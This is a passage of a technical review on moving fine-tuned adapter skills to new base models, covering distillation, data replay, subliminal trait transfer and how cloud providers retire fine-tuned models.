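On a OnePlus 15, Heirloom took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery to move a typical user's tagger (83 stored films) to Qwen3.5-4B with a fixed eight passes over the prompts. Retraining from the tags took about 10 minutes and used 5.3% of the battery, mainly because it needed only two passes. Searching for the best number of passes raised Heirloom's time to 71 minutes and barely improved accuracy on this task, so the phone can skip the search.

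Migrating without any stored user history takes more time and battery power. With 512 public prompts and four passes, the migration took about two hours and an estimated 60% of a full charge. Including the search for the best length, it would take 14.8 hours and four full charges.

The two-phase design was necessary for this model because the phone's free memory fell to 2.2 GB while the new base was training, and the old base needs 3.9 GB.

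### Inventing the prompts

An owner with no stored inputs and no source of public ones needs to generate prompts that resemble the lost training data. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first of several methods that start from five saved examples. The new base model generates more prompts in the style of the examples, the old specialised model answers them, and a new adapter is trained on the answers.

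While the original training data is still available, the owner trains a second small adapter, the discriminator, to tell real prompts from ones the old base generated. At the upgrade, the method keeps a new prompt only if the discriminator classifies it as real, and continues until it has as many prompts as the original training set, usually 250.

Wang and colleagues compared several sources of prompts on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, when moving from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B.

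| Prompts for the new model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (bare new model) | 37.85 |
| Random Wikipedia text | 37.32 |
| The five saved examples only | 39.82 |
| Invented prompts, unfiltered | 41.95 |
| Invented prompts, filtered | 43.41 |

The old specialised model had scored 43.32%. Wikipedia text had no effect, so the prompts have to resemble the task. The filter added about 1.5 points, less than the invented prompts did.

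The method failed on tasks that the prompt writer misunderstood. In one BIG-Bench task, the model must say what a pronoun refers to or that the sentence is ambiguous. Some of the invented questions copied this format but had no correct answer among the options. Raising the number of saved examples from 5 to 15 improved accuracy on that task by 13%.

A discriminator has to exist before the data disappears, so Trans-LoRA can't help an owner who did not plan for it. Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues (2026), in *TuneShift-KD*, replaced the discriminator with a comparison that needs only the old base, the old adapter and five examples. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, writes new prompts in batches of 20. The old base answers each prompt with and without its adapter, and the specialised version scores both answers by perplexity:

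PPL(y) = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ) )

N is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(yᵢ) is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and 1.5 means the geometric mean of the token probabilities was about two thirds. The method keeps a prompt if the specialised model's own answer has a perplexity below 1.5 and the bare model's answer has a perplexity of 1.5 or above. Fine-tuning has evidently changed the answers to these prompts, and the specialised model is confident in the new ones. The kept prompts then become examples for writing the next batch.

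The filter made a large difference on GSM8K, the school maths test, and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. These are the accuracies in percent, all for moves from a smaller to a larger model in the same family.

| Task and models | Old model, specialised | New model, bare | New model, all invented prompts | New model, filtered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Gemma 2B → 7B | 15.2 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 44.8 |
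| Maths, Llama 2 7B → 13B | 19.5 | 27.9 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| Python, Gemma 2B → 7B | 40.9 | 37.8 | 35.8 | 51.2 |
| Python, Llama 2 7B → 13B | 28.2 | 36.9 | 29.4 | 40.2 |

Training on all the invented prompts never improved the new model and usually made it worse. Guan and colleagues report slightly larger gains than Trans-LoRA in all six comparisons, though they took Trans-LoRA's results from its paper because its released code was incomplete.

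In Jung and Kim (2025), in *TiTok*, the filtering goes down to single tokens. The old specialised model writes both the prompts and the answers, starting again from five examples. Each token yᵢ of an answer then gets an excess score:

S(yᵢ) = log p_adapter(yᵢ) − log p_base(yᵢ)

If the old base gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the adapter raises it to 0.8, the score is ln 8, or about 2.1. A token that was already likely without the adapter and remains so with it scores near zero. The method keeps the half of the answers with the highest average scores and usually trains on the top 70% of their tokens. When the old and new models use different tokenizers, it aligns the two tokenizations of each answer and selects the new tokens that cover the same characters as the selected old ones.

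On BIG-Bench Hard, transfer from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B raised the new model's score from 46.9% to 48.8%, compared with 47.3% for ordinary distillation. Jung and Kim report an average relative improvement of 9.9% over the bare new models. Much of that comes from a test in which the old and new base models were the same and a low headline score rose from 0.117 to 0.161.

Adapters for the same task on different models have almost nothing in common as weights, but they change many of the same tokens. Jung and Kim compared specialised versions of two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and looked at the 20% of tokens that each adapter had changed most. The two sets overlapped by about 60%, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

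It is hard to tell from these three papers how much of a skill transferred. Their main comparisons set the taught model against the bare new model and rival methods, but not against an adapter trained on the new base from the original data, so recovered lift can't be calculated. Wang and colleagues call their transfer lossless because the new model usually beat both the old specialised model and the bare new one, which is a lower standard than matching such an adapter.

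Chen and colleagues tried both earlier filters in Heirloom, choosing 512 prompts from 2,048 that the new base had written. Compared with unfiltered prompts, the discriminator made almost no difference, and the perplexity rule lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The team had to adapt both filters to a task with fixed labels, so this doesn't refute the original results. The perplexity rule may also suit a general ability better than a personal taste. It favours prompts where the adapter changed the answer, but a person's taste also includes the films they tag as most people would.

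### Inheriting the old model's mistakes

Distillation passes on the teacher's wrong answers along with the right ones, as Chen and colleagues saw in the film tags. Heirloom's students kept more of the old model's correct answers than retraining did on two of the three upgrades. Their rates of negative flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong, were 14% and 13%, compared with 21% and 17% for retraining. But retraining corrected more of the old model's mistakes. A user who wants the new phone to behave like the old one may prefer the distilled adapter even when its average accuracy is slightly lower.

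Training on a weaker teacher's examples can also make a student worse. Llama 2 13B solved 36.9% of the Python problems at first and 29.4% after training on all of the 7B teacher's invented examples, close to the teacher's 28.2%.

Students often outperformed their teachers. With filtered prompts, the Gemma 7B student solved 51.2% of the Python problems, about ten percentage points more than its teacher and thirteen more than it had solved before this training. The most plausible explanation is that the teacher's answers showed the student what sort of program the task called for, while the student's ability to program came from its own pretraining. If so, the teacher's ability doesn't limit the student's. But if the new base model lacks a skill, such as one person's taste in headlines, the student can learn it only from the old model's answers, so it is unlikely to surpass the old model.

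### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that distillation can pass on traits that are not visible in the training text, an effect they named subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student built on the same base model came to prefer owls after training on them. The preference generally did not pass on when the base models differed.

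A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Let the student start at the weights θ, and let the teacher be θ + τ, where τ is a small update that includes the liking for owls. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jτ, where J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, the step is

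s = η Jᵀ J τ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's update is

s · τ = η |Jτ|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it towards them. The numbers carry the owls because the same weights produce both.

The argument fails if the student has a different base, because τ has no particular meaning in the student's coordinates and the overlap has no reason to be positive. Hidden traits are therefore mainly a risk in upgrades that continue from the old weights, such as refreshes. Training a new generation from scratch should block them, but it won't stop visible habits such as a tone of voice or a repeated error.

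*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) looks at what happens to a hidden trait after the student moves on to other data. Xu trained small models on number sequences from an owl-loving teacher and compared them with copies trained on numbers from the unmodified base model. Training software keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the first moment, to smooth each step. Xu copied only this average from the owl run into the matching neutral run. This didn't change the neutral model's weights or outputs, but once training continued on data with no owl signal, its weights began to drift away from those of the same model without the copied average.

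Whether the trait appeared depended on the later training. Xu put the same stored difference through three training routes designed to pull in different directions. He measured how much more likely an owl answer became relative to a reference answer, on a logarithmic scale where 0.69 is a doubling. The average effects on Qwen2.5-0.5B were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. Of 42 routes made from randomly ordered ordinary data, 29 had a positive effect and 13 a negative one.

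These models have about a billion parameters or fewer, and the follow-up training lasted 8 to 16 steps, so the experiments show a mechanism but don't measure how often it matters in practice. They suggest that a test right after distillation can miss a trait that further training brings out. An adapter file contains only weights, so an owner who saves the adapter and later resumes training with a fresh optimizer would lose the part of the difference held in the optimizer's running average but keep the part already in the weights.

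### Recording the old model before it disappears

A phone using Heirloom has to keep the old base model until it has saved the teacher's outputs. A company that fine-tuned a hosted model can collect its answers only while the provider still runs it.

The old model's answers can be saved and reused after the model is retired. Heirloom's label probabilities for 512 film descriptions take up about 15 KB. Neither label probabilities nor written answers depend on the old model's vocabulary, so the same record could train an adapter for every later base model. Alternatively, each new model could teach the next. Wang and colleagues tested this by moving reasoning skills from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B, then to Gemma 7B. Gemma 7B scored 45.0%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from Llama 2 7B. The extra step did no harm on average, but in a longer chain each model could pass its errors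 on to the next.

Saving the original teacher's answers avoids the chain, but the record covers only the prompts that someone thought to save. If a fine-tune contains a rule for an unusual kind of invoice and no saved prompt includes one, the rule is lost when the old model stops running.

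## Retraining from stored data and training environments

Data replay means retraining the new base model on stored examples or in training environments. Retention and recovered lift measure other methods against this baseline. Data replay works across any upgrade because it doesn't use the old model's weights.

Replay can also improve on the old model more than distillation can, because it trains on the correct answers rather than the old model's mistakes. In the film-tagging test by Chen and colleagues, replay beat the old personal model by more than two points on both Qwen upgrades, while distillation stayed closer to the old model's accuracy.

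### What the owner has to keep

To replay training for a task with known answers, developers need the inputs, the correct answers and the training recipe, including the learning rate, number of passes over the data and prompt format. These records are easy to lose. *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026) reports that the developers kept no record of the training data for one adapter, and that another adapter trained for four passes but has a training record for only the last. Nobody could repeat either run exactly on a new base model.

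Even a complete recipe may need new settings for the new model, as it did in the film-tagging test, so the owner also needs some labelled examples held back from training to tune the settings and check the result.

Some skills come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The quantity that training tries to raise is the average score

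J = E[ r(x, y) ]

where x is a task, y is an attempt that the model writes itself, and r is the grader's score. The old model appears nowhere in this formula. To replay the training, the owner needs the tasks, the grader and the environment, meaning whatever the model acts on, such as a database or a website. Transcripts from the old model are unnecessary, and the new model may find solutions that the old one never did.

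*Knowing When Not to Reuse* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba Cloud study of repeated updates to Qwen3-4B, includes a thorough record of one update. The update adds 260 examples of database queries with written reasoning. The record lists its requirements, including working copies of the databases, a description of their structure and a compatible model version. It also lists reasons to reject the update, such as a different database dialect or output format. The data, settings and scoring program each have a digital fingerprint, so a later user can check that nobody has altered them.

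A new training run can also damage abilities that the new base model already has. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), training on some of the pretraining data alongside the new data greatly reduces this damage, and text the model generates also works if the pretraining data is unavailable. An owner therefore doesn't need to store general text, but does need to store private examples, because a new base model has never seen them and can't generate them.

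### Cutting the cost with the old adapter

*ReLoRA* estimates that a provider with 2,000 adapters would need 8,000 GPU-hours of retraining for every base-model upgrade, or a little over three days on 100 Nvidia A100 chips. This assumes that each adapter has a moderately sized dataset and takes 4 hours to retrain on one chip. The paper's own runs from scratch averaged about 35 hours per task on other hardware, with training sets of 11,000 to 550,000 examples.

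Their method keeps the stored data but starts training from the old adapter. They measure its speed by time to readiness, the time from the base-model update until the new adapter reaches a chosen accuracy.

For the copying test that led to this method, they trained LLaMA3.1-8B further on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, computer-science papers and news articles, with 6,000 steps for each, and saved a version after every stage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, an old adapter lost accuracy on all four versions, but each version still scored higher with the adapter than without it. They suggest that the adapter did best on the final version because news resembles the model's original pretraining text more than the other three kinds of text do.

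Since the old adapter was still useful, they looked for a better way to combine it with the upgrade. Training starts from

S = α·Π(Δ) + β·τ

Here τ is the old adapter's update, Δ is the change that the upgrade made to the base model, and Π(Δ) is that change compressed to the adapter's rank. A search tests 20 pairs of the weights α and β on 512 labelled examples and keeps the best pair. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new pair based on the results of earlier ones. On MMLU the search took 76 minutes, compared with 346 minutes for a grid search of 100 pairs.

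In a preliminary test, the researchers upgraded the model with the OpenOrca instructions. On 20News, where the model sorts documents into 20 topics, accuracy was 35.6% with plain addition (α = β = 1) and 77.2% with α = 0.6 and β = 1.9. On MMLU, tuning α and β raised accuracy from 52.4% to 73.4%. In the main tests, the search always produced a β between 1.4 and 1.9, so the old adapter's corrections had to be stronger on the new model than on the old one.

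The benefit over copying the old adapter is probably smaller than the jump from 35.6% to 77.2%. The paper's scoring formula attaches S to the upgraded model, which already contains all of Δ. Plain addition would then apply much of the upgrade twice, while copying the old adapter unchanged would correspond to α = 0 and β = 1. The 77.2% is also higher than the 76.6% the method reached on 20News after full training, so those two results probably come from different test conditions.

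Training then continues on the stored data, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. With A₀ and B₀ for the thin tables at the start, the loss is

task loss + (λ/2) · ( ‖A − A₀‖² + ‖B − B₀‖² )

In the first stage, λ is 0.001, which keeps the adapter near its starting point while it recovers quickly. In the second stage, λ drops to 0.0001 so the adapter can fit the task more closely. On MMLU, this schedule cut the training needed to reach the target accuracy from 847 steps to 625 and raised final accuracy from 83.1% to 83.9%.

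The researchers tested the method on six tasks after the OpenOrca upgrade. The accuracies below are percentages, and the times cover complete runs on all six tasks, including the search.

| Method | MMLU | 20News | Average of six tasks | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New adapter trained from scratch | 81.4 | 76.2 | 88.8 | 12,628 |
| Old adapter copied, then trained | 82.5 | 76.4 | 89.2 | 6,671 |
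| ReLoRA | 83.9 | 76.6 | 89.9 | 5,437 |

ReLoRA took 43% as long as training from scratch. At that rate, the 8,000 GPU-hours would fall to about 3,400. Most of the saving came from starting with the copied adapter, which alone cut the time to 53%.

The paper's headline figure, a time to readiness up to 8.9 times shorter, is less reliable. It comes from MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. ReLoRA reached 91% accuracy on MNLI in 28,802 seconds, and the paper gives 255,328 seconds for training from scratch. But the paper also lists the entire from-scratch run as taking 2,791 minutes, or about 167,000 seconds. If that total is right, the speed-up was at most 5.8 times.

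Chen and colleagues found that the old adapter was a poor starting point, even on a refresh. They compared it with an adapter that the vendor had already trained for the same task, whereas ReLoRA compared it with a random start. An old adapter may therefore be a better starting point than a random one but a worse one than an adapter made for the new model.

ReLoRA needs labelled data and two base models whose weight tables have the same shapes. In the main tests, the researchers simulated the upgrades with rank-64 LoRA training, much as Khan and colleagues did in their copying experiments, so the results don't cover a change of model generation. PorTAL can handle such a change, and it roughly halved the labelled examples needed for a new Qwen model.

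### Starting from another model's adapter

*GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an adapter already trained on another model for a related task. Its library has 28 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text model, and about 20 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a close relative that also processes images. For each new task, the system picks the adapter whose description is most similar to the task's. It then trains that adapter further on the image-capable model, using up to 3,000 labelled examples of the new task.

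The two models produce different activations for the same text, so an adapter from the text model needs a translation. Dinh and colleagues ran 461 text sequences through both models and fitted a matrix T for each set of adapter inputs:

X_new · T ≈ X_old

X_new is the image-capable model's activations, and X_old is the text model's. Replacing the adapter's table A with ATᵀ gives the adapter roughly the inputs it had on the text model. The method doesn't translate the adapter's output side, which has to adjust during training. Training changes A and B but keeps T fixed. The system then multiplies T into A, which leaves an ordinary adapter. The same set of T matrices works for every adapter moved between the two models.

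On ten text tasks, this start gave an average accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for a random start. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on one task, deciding whether a story contains the answer to a question, and by an average of 0.8 points on the other nine. On five tasks with images, where the adapters fitted the model without translation, the average gain was 2.1 points.

The text result doesn't show how much the translation contributed, because adapter size may explain some of the difference. The random-start adapters all had rank 16, while those in the text library had ranks from 8 to 128. The image tasks are a cleaner test because both adapters were the same size. Dinh and colleagues chose tasks for which the library had a related adapter, and they tested only one pair of models. Both versions trained for eight passes over the data, so the experiment shows slightly better accuracy from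 the same data but no saving in training time.

### Whether stored data ages

Replay assumes that the old examples still teach the right thing. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) examines a skill for which this assumption fails, which is judging answers. A judge is a model that reads two answers to a question and picks the better one, and developers use judges to evaluate and train other models. Judges learn from answers by the models available at the time, but they may later have to assess answers from newer models.

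The main experiments used 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems. Singh and colleagues paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. Older models, such as Gemma-2-9B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and newer or larger ones, such as Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained separate judges on answers from the weaker and stronger groups, using three base models and three training methods.

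In all nine combinations, judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse when assessing the stronger models' answers. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers always did better on the same test, by up to 7.6 points, so subtler mistakes by the stronger models would not fully explain the drop. Each comparison used the same base model and training method for both judges, so the difference came from the data. The judges trained on the stronger models' answers also assessed the weaker models' answers about as well as the other judges did, and better with some training methods.

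Training a better base model on old judging data would therefore leave out the kind of answers the new judge most needs in its training. Adding recent examples helps. When Singh and colleagues trained the older judges further on the stronger models' answers, two of the three nearly matched judges trained only on those answers.

Demonstrations written by weaker models can become outdated in a similar way, as the unfiltered Python examples in Guan and colleagues' test suggest. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further risk, model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the variety of the original data. This can happen even while the share of correct answers rises.

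A correct final answer stays useful longer than a worked solution. An owner who stores questions, verified answers and a way to check new attempts can have a current model write new worked solutions. Some reinforcement-learning methods train judge models directly on correct verdicts and need no written explanations.

A training recipe may also stop working as the model changes. Li and colleagues drew on experience with one set of tasks in finance, database queries and function calling, and tried 24 updates on related tasks. Compared with matched control runs, 11 updates improved the score on the target task, 3 made no difference and 10 lowered it. Even a successful update could hurt performance elsewhere. One ordinary training run raised accuracy on database queries by 2.25 points but lowered a measure of instruction following by 22.7.

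Only four of the 24 updates changed the score on the target task by a point or more, and four of the ten drops were a difference of one test question each. Each comparison used only one random seed. The ten drops are better evidence that the effects are hard to predict than that old recipes are harmful.

A separate experiment gave several strategies the same budget of 36 GPU-hours. Reusing every eligible update in turn left the average score on the three tasks at 42.5%, the same as the original model's. Li and colleagues' own strategy reached 47.0%. It scores each past update by

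Q = S · A

where S is the strength of the evidence that the update worked before and A is how well the current model and data match its requirements. Both run from 0 to 1. The system rejects an update if Q is below 0.3 or if there is a known conflict, such as an incompatible output format. It trains fully at once only if Q is at least 0.7 and the evidence comes from repeated controlled runs. Otherwise it runs a short trial if it can.

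Short trials using about a fifth of the full training budget correctly predicted the direction of the change for 20 of 24 updates. An owner could run the same kind of trial before replaying a long training run. The experiments cover successive versions of one 4-billion-parameter model, and a new generation would differ from the old model far more than those versions do from each other.

### Experience that nobody can replay

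Farhadzadeh and colleagues point out that owners may lack the original data by the time a new base model arrives. Sometimes they have deleted it deliberately. Chen and colleagues note that keeping a user's film tags for a future upgrade conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that a service should hold no more personal data than it needs. Once the tags are deleted, the owner has to use distillation instead.

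Live interactions are hard to replay even with complete logs. A customer-service transcript records how a customer responded to what the old model wrote. If the new model asks a different question, the log contains no reply to it. If the new model made the same choice as the old one 80% of the time at each step, it would follow the recorded path through a ten-step conversation only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The new model can still learn to imitate the successful transcripts, but it would then be learning from a weaker model. To practise its own choices, it would need new customers or simulated ones, and a simulation may miss what made the real conversations difficult.

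An environment may also have changed since the original training. Suppose a company trained a model to file expense claims on its website and has since redesigned the site. The new model could repeat the training on a saved copy of the old site, but it would learn where the old buttons were. On the current site, the model would learn the right layout, but the old grader may check for a confirmation page that no longer exists, in which case the company would have to write a new grader before training could start.

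## What happens to fine-tunes when providers retire models

In the experiments so far, the researchers had access to both base models and could choose how to move a skill. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model has fewer options, because the provider keeps the base model and the fine-tune on its own servers and decides when to shut them down. The customer never receives the adapter file, so it can't copy or convert it. After the shutdown, the customer has only its training data and any model answers it saved.

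### OpenAI closes the models and the training service

OpenAI states on its deprecations page that fine-tuned models follow the same shutdown schedule as their base models. On 14 January 2027 it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with the fine-tunes built on them.

OpenAI announced this on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. Its stated minimum notice is six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, and the page doesn't explain why this notice was shorter. Five months earlier, a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* had asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another replied that the GPT-4.1 models had no shutdown date yet and that six months' notice was likely.

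OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Customers may not be able to fine-tune it, because OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Everyone else can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned the day before that deadline would be usable for nine days.

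In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide listed only GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano as models that customers could train on examples of correct answers. The list did not include GPT-5, which was ten months old. GPT-6 Luna is newer than the list, but even if OpenAI opened it to training, customers could train it only until 6 January, when training on the other models also ends. Even data replay needs a base model that the owner is allowed to train, and OpenAI's customers will soon have none.

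Customers whose fine-tuned models are retired can take their data to another provider or try to describe the skill in the new model's prompt. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the outputs before switching. It is closing its evaluation tool on 30 November 2026 and recommends an outside one, Promptfoo.

OpenAI had retired fine-tunes before, in January 2024, when it shut down the original GPT-3 models they were built on. Customers who had built them had to train again from their data, but OpenAI offered new base models to train on.

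### How long a base model lasts

The GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months later. The table lists the lifespans of other models, calculated from the schedules of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud.

| Model | Provider | Version or release date | Shutdown | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (second version) | Google Cloud | 24 September 2024 | 24 September 2025 | 12 |
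| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google Cloud | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | Microsoft | 7 August 2025 | 6 February 2027 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned versions | Microsoft | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2027 | 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 18 July 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 30 |

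A fine-tune can be used for less time than its base model, because someone has to train and test it first. A team that started work on GPT-4.1 six months after its release and took two months to finish would be able to use the result at OpenAI for 13 months.

Providers choose these dates for commercial reasons, so the dates are weak evidence of whether a skill would carry over to a new model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 a month before the older GPT-4.1, and Microsoft will run GPT-5 for two months longer than OpenAI will. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

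### Microsoft's extra year

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models from its own servers, retires fine-tunes in two phases, first ending training and later ending use. Under its June 2026 schedule, the base GPT-4.1 model retires on 14 October 2026. Existing customers can keep training new fine-tunes of it until at least 14 April 2027 and can use them until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's customers lose theirs.

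davevoutila (2025), in *What’s new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning*, a post on Microsoft's product blog, explained the first such extension, for GPT-4o, by saying that not every customer had the capacity to retrain and evaluate in the few months left. Microsoft charges no extra fee for it.

The retirement dates have since changed. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), posted in February 2026, gave 31 March 2027 as the last day for fine-tuned GPT-4o. By June, Microsoft's schedule listed 1 October 2027. In the February post, Microsoft also invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and fine-tune the same two models again on its service. An adapter trained at OpenAI should fit the same base model on Microsoft's servers exactly, but customers don't have the adapter file, so they have to pay for a second training run.

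According to the same post, hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of these models. This is about the closest any provider comes to giving a count, and none publishes how many customers rebuilt a fine-tune after a retirement or how many gave it up.

Microsoft's extension also only postpones the problem. In May 2026, Microsoft's list of models open to supervised fine-tuning included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several open models, but nothing from the GPT-5 generation. Not every model gets the extra year, either. According to a notice from the software vendor Portkey, *Microsoft is retiring Mistral-large-2411 on Azure AI Foundry on January 30, 2026* (2026), the model's retirement also affected the fine-tunes built on it.

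### Google's moving dates

Google's tuned models also depend on their base models. A Google notice quoted by dflorez, a customer, listed the fine-tuned versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash as discontinued along with the originals. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model, including for tuning, one month before its retirement date.

Google has often postponed the dates on which it retires models. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model based on this*, Cristobal reported that his tuned model was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and asked whether he would have to pay for tuning again each time Google replaced the base model. Google later moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash to 31 March and then to 1 June. In April 2026 it moved the shutdown of the Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October (Google Cloud, 2026).

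Postponements give owners more time but also make retraining hard to plan. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* describes how, in September 2026, a user who relied on a tuned version of that model found one Google page with no shutdown date and another that listed 20 October.

Unlike OpenAI, Google lets customers tune the models that replace retired ones. Google Cloud previewed tuning for two Gemini 3 models in the summer of 2026. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), this tuning became generally available on 19 October, three days after the earliest retirement date for Gemini 2.5, and tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November. Customers who kept their training data can therefore use it to tune a newer model without leaving Google.

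A successor that can be tuned may still not fit the old setup. Google's announcements name only models from the smaller Flash line, while *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints* describes a production service that runs on the larger Pro model. The owner of the tuned Flash-Lite model processed requests in batches, and pointed out that Google did not support batch processing for tuned Gemini 3 models. Google began running the plain Gemini 3.8 Flash in Canada on 9 November, but it serves tuned versions only through its American, European and global endpoints, so a company that must process its data in Canada can use the new model but not a tuned version.

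### Open models and their hosts

Hosts of open models also retire them, sometimes at shorter notice. Databricks, which hosts both open and commercial models, gives customers 30 or 90 days' notice under its *AI models maintenance policy*, after which any workload still using the model stops. On 27 February 2026 it removed Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two of the models in Khan and colleagues' copying experiments, from its reserved-capacity service. It recommended replacing them with a Llama 3.2, 3.3 or 4 model of similar size, which for Mistral users means switching to a different model family.

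Refreshes can come much faster than new generations. Google Cloud added the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 14 October 2026 and an update of it on 16 November. Databricks dropped the original three days later. Under its *Deprecations* policy, Together AI treats a new version from the same lineage as an upgrade and redirects customers to it. This is convenient for users of the plain model, but a host that did the same beneath a customer's adapter would in effect copy the adapter onto a refreshed base, risking losses like those in the film-tagging test.

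Unlike with a closed model, the owner of a fine-tuned open model can take both the fine-tune and its base model elsewhere. Together AI's *Train & improve high-quality, fast models* page offers customers the fine-tuned model as a download, and anyone can keep a copy of an open base. Together AI also lets customers reserve a dedicated server by the month for some models that it no longer offers on demand. The old fine-tune then works as well as before, for as long as the owner pays for the machines.

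When a host retires a model, this owner may need to move the files but doesn't have to retrain. Retraining becomes worthwhile when a new base model is enough of an improvement to justify the work. Retirement lists therefore don't show how often owners of open models change base models, or how many keep the old one for years.

### Apple's one-version rule

An Apple adapter works with only one version of the on-device model, and this was true even during testing. Apple's version history lists two test releases of the toolkit before the full one, and the second came with a new base model. A developer who had trained an adapter on the first test release had to train a new one before the full release.

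Apple warned developers that the requirements for training adapters, and for retraining them after system updates, were steep. It advised them to first try better prompts or give the model tools that fetch outside information. Apple also told developers to set up a standard test and run it on every adapter for every model version. Developers who wanted faster responses could also train a small draft model, which predicts the next few tokens for the main model to check. The draft model had to match the adapter, so it needed retraining too.

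Apple followed the same practice for its own features. *Introducing Apple's On Device and Server Foundation Models*, a repost of Apple's description of its models, mentions infrastructure that Apple built to retrain, test and deploy its adapters rapidly when the base model or the training data changes. Apple controls both the base model and the adapters, so it could have looked for a way to convert the adapters instead.

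Outside developers lost even that route with OS 27. A reply in scwl's Apple forum thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, said the toolkit was deprecated and pointed developers to Core AI, a different framework.

### A fine-tune rebuilt on a newer model

It is hard to find detailed public accounts of a company moving its own specialised model to a new open base, including what it reused and how long the work took. The clearest report of a rebuilt fine-tune, *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, concerns closed models. It is a request on Google's developer forum to postpone the end of life of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The poster's company used the model to read scanned documents, extract data from them and write summaries, and had fine-tuned both the old model and two possible successors. These are the accuracies, in percent, on the company's own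 test.

| Model | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 96.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87 | 95 |

Before fine-tuning, Gemini 2.5 Flash performed as well as the old model, but it gained only 5.5 points from fine-tuning, compared with the old model's 8. The old specialised model made one error per 100 test items, while its two rebuilt versions made 3.5 and 5. Moving to Gemini 2.5 Flash would also have raised the price of a million output tokens from about $0.40 to $2.50.

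The post's author was arguing for an extension and so had a reason to stress the losses. The post doesn't give the size of the test or the training settings. The settings could matter a great deal, as they did when Chen and colleagues retrained their film taggers.

The company had planned to accept Flash-Lite's lower accuracy until a Gemini 3 version appeared. When the author wrote, Google was due to shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 31 March 2026 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 22 July, so the rebuilt fine-tune would have lasted less than four months.

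## Skills kept as text, code and memory instead of weights

A company that loses its fine-tune at OpenAI, and will soon be unable to train another there, can still describe the skill in the new model's prompt. Written instructions don't depend on any base model's weights or vocabulary, because each model converts the words into its own tokens. Any model can therefore read them, just as a refreshed base model can load an old adapter, but the new model may still follow them badly.

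### What a skill file contains

Suppose a company wants its expense reports in a house format. It could fine-tune a model on past reports, or it could write a page that lists the columns and rounding rules and add a script that builds the spreadsheet. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor, can read the page and run the script. The program around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, carries out the actions the model chooses and controls what text the model sees. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses.

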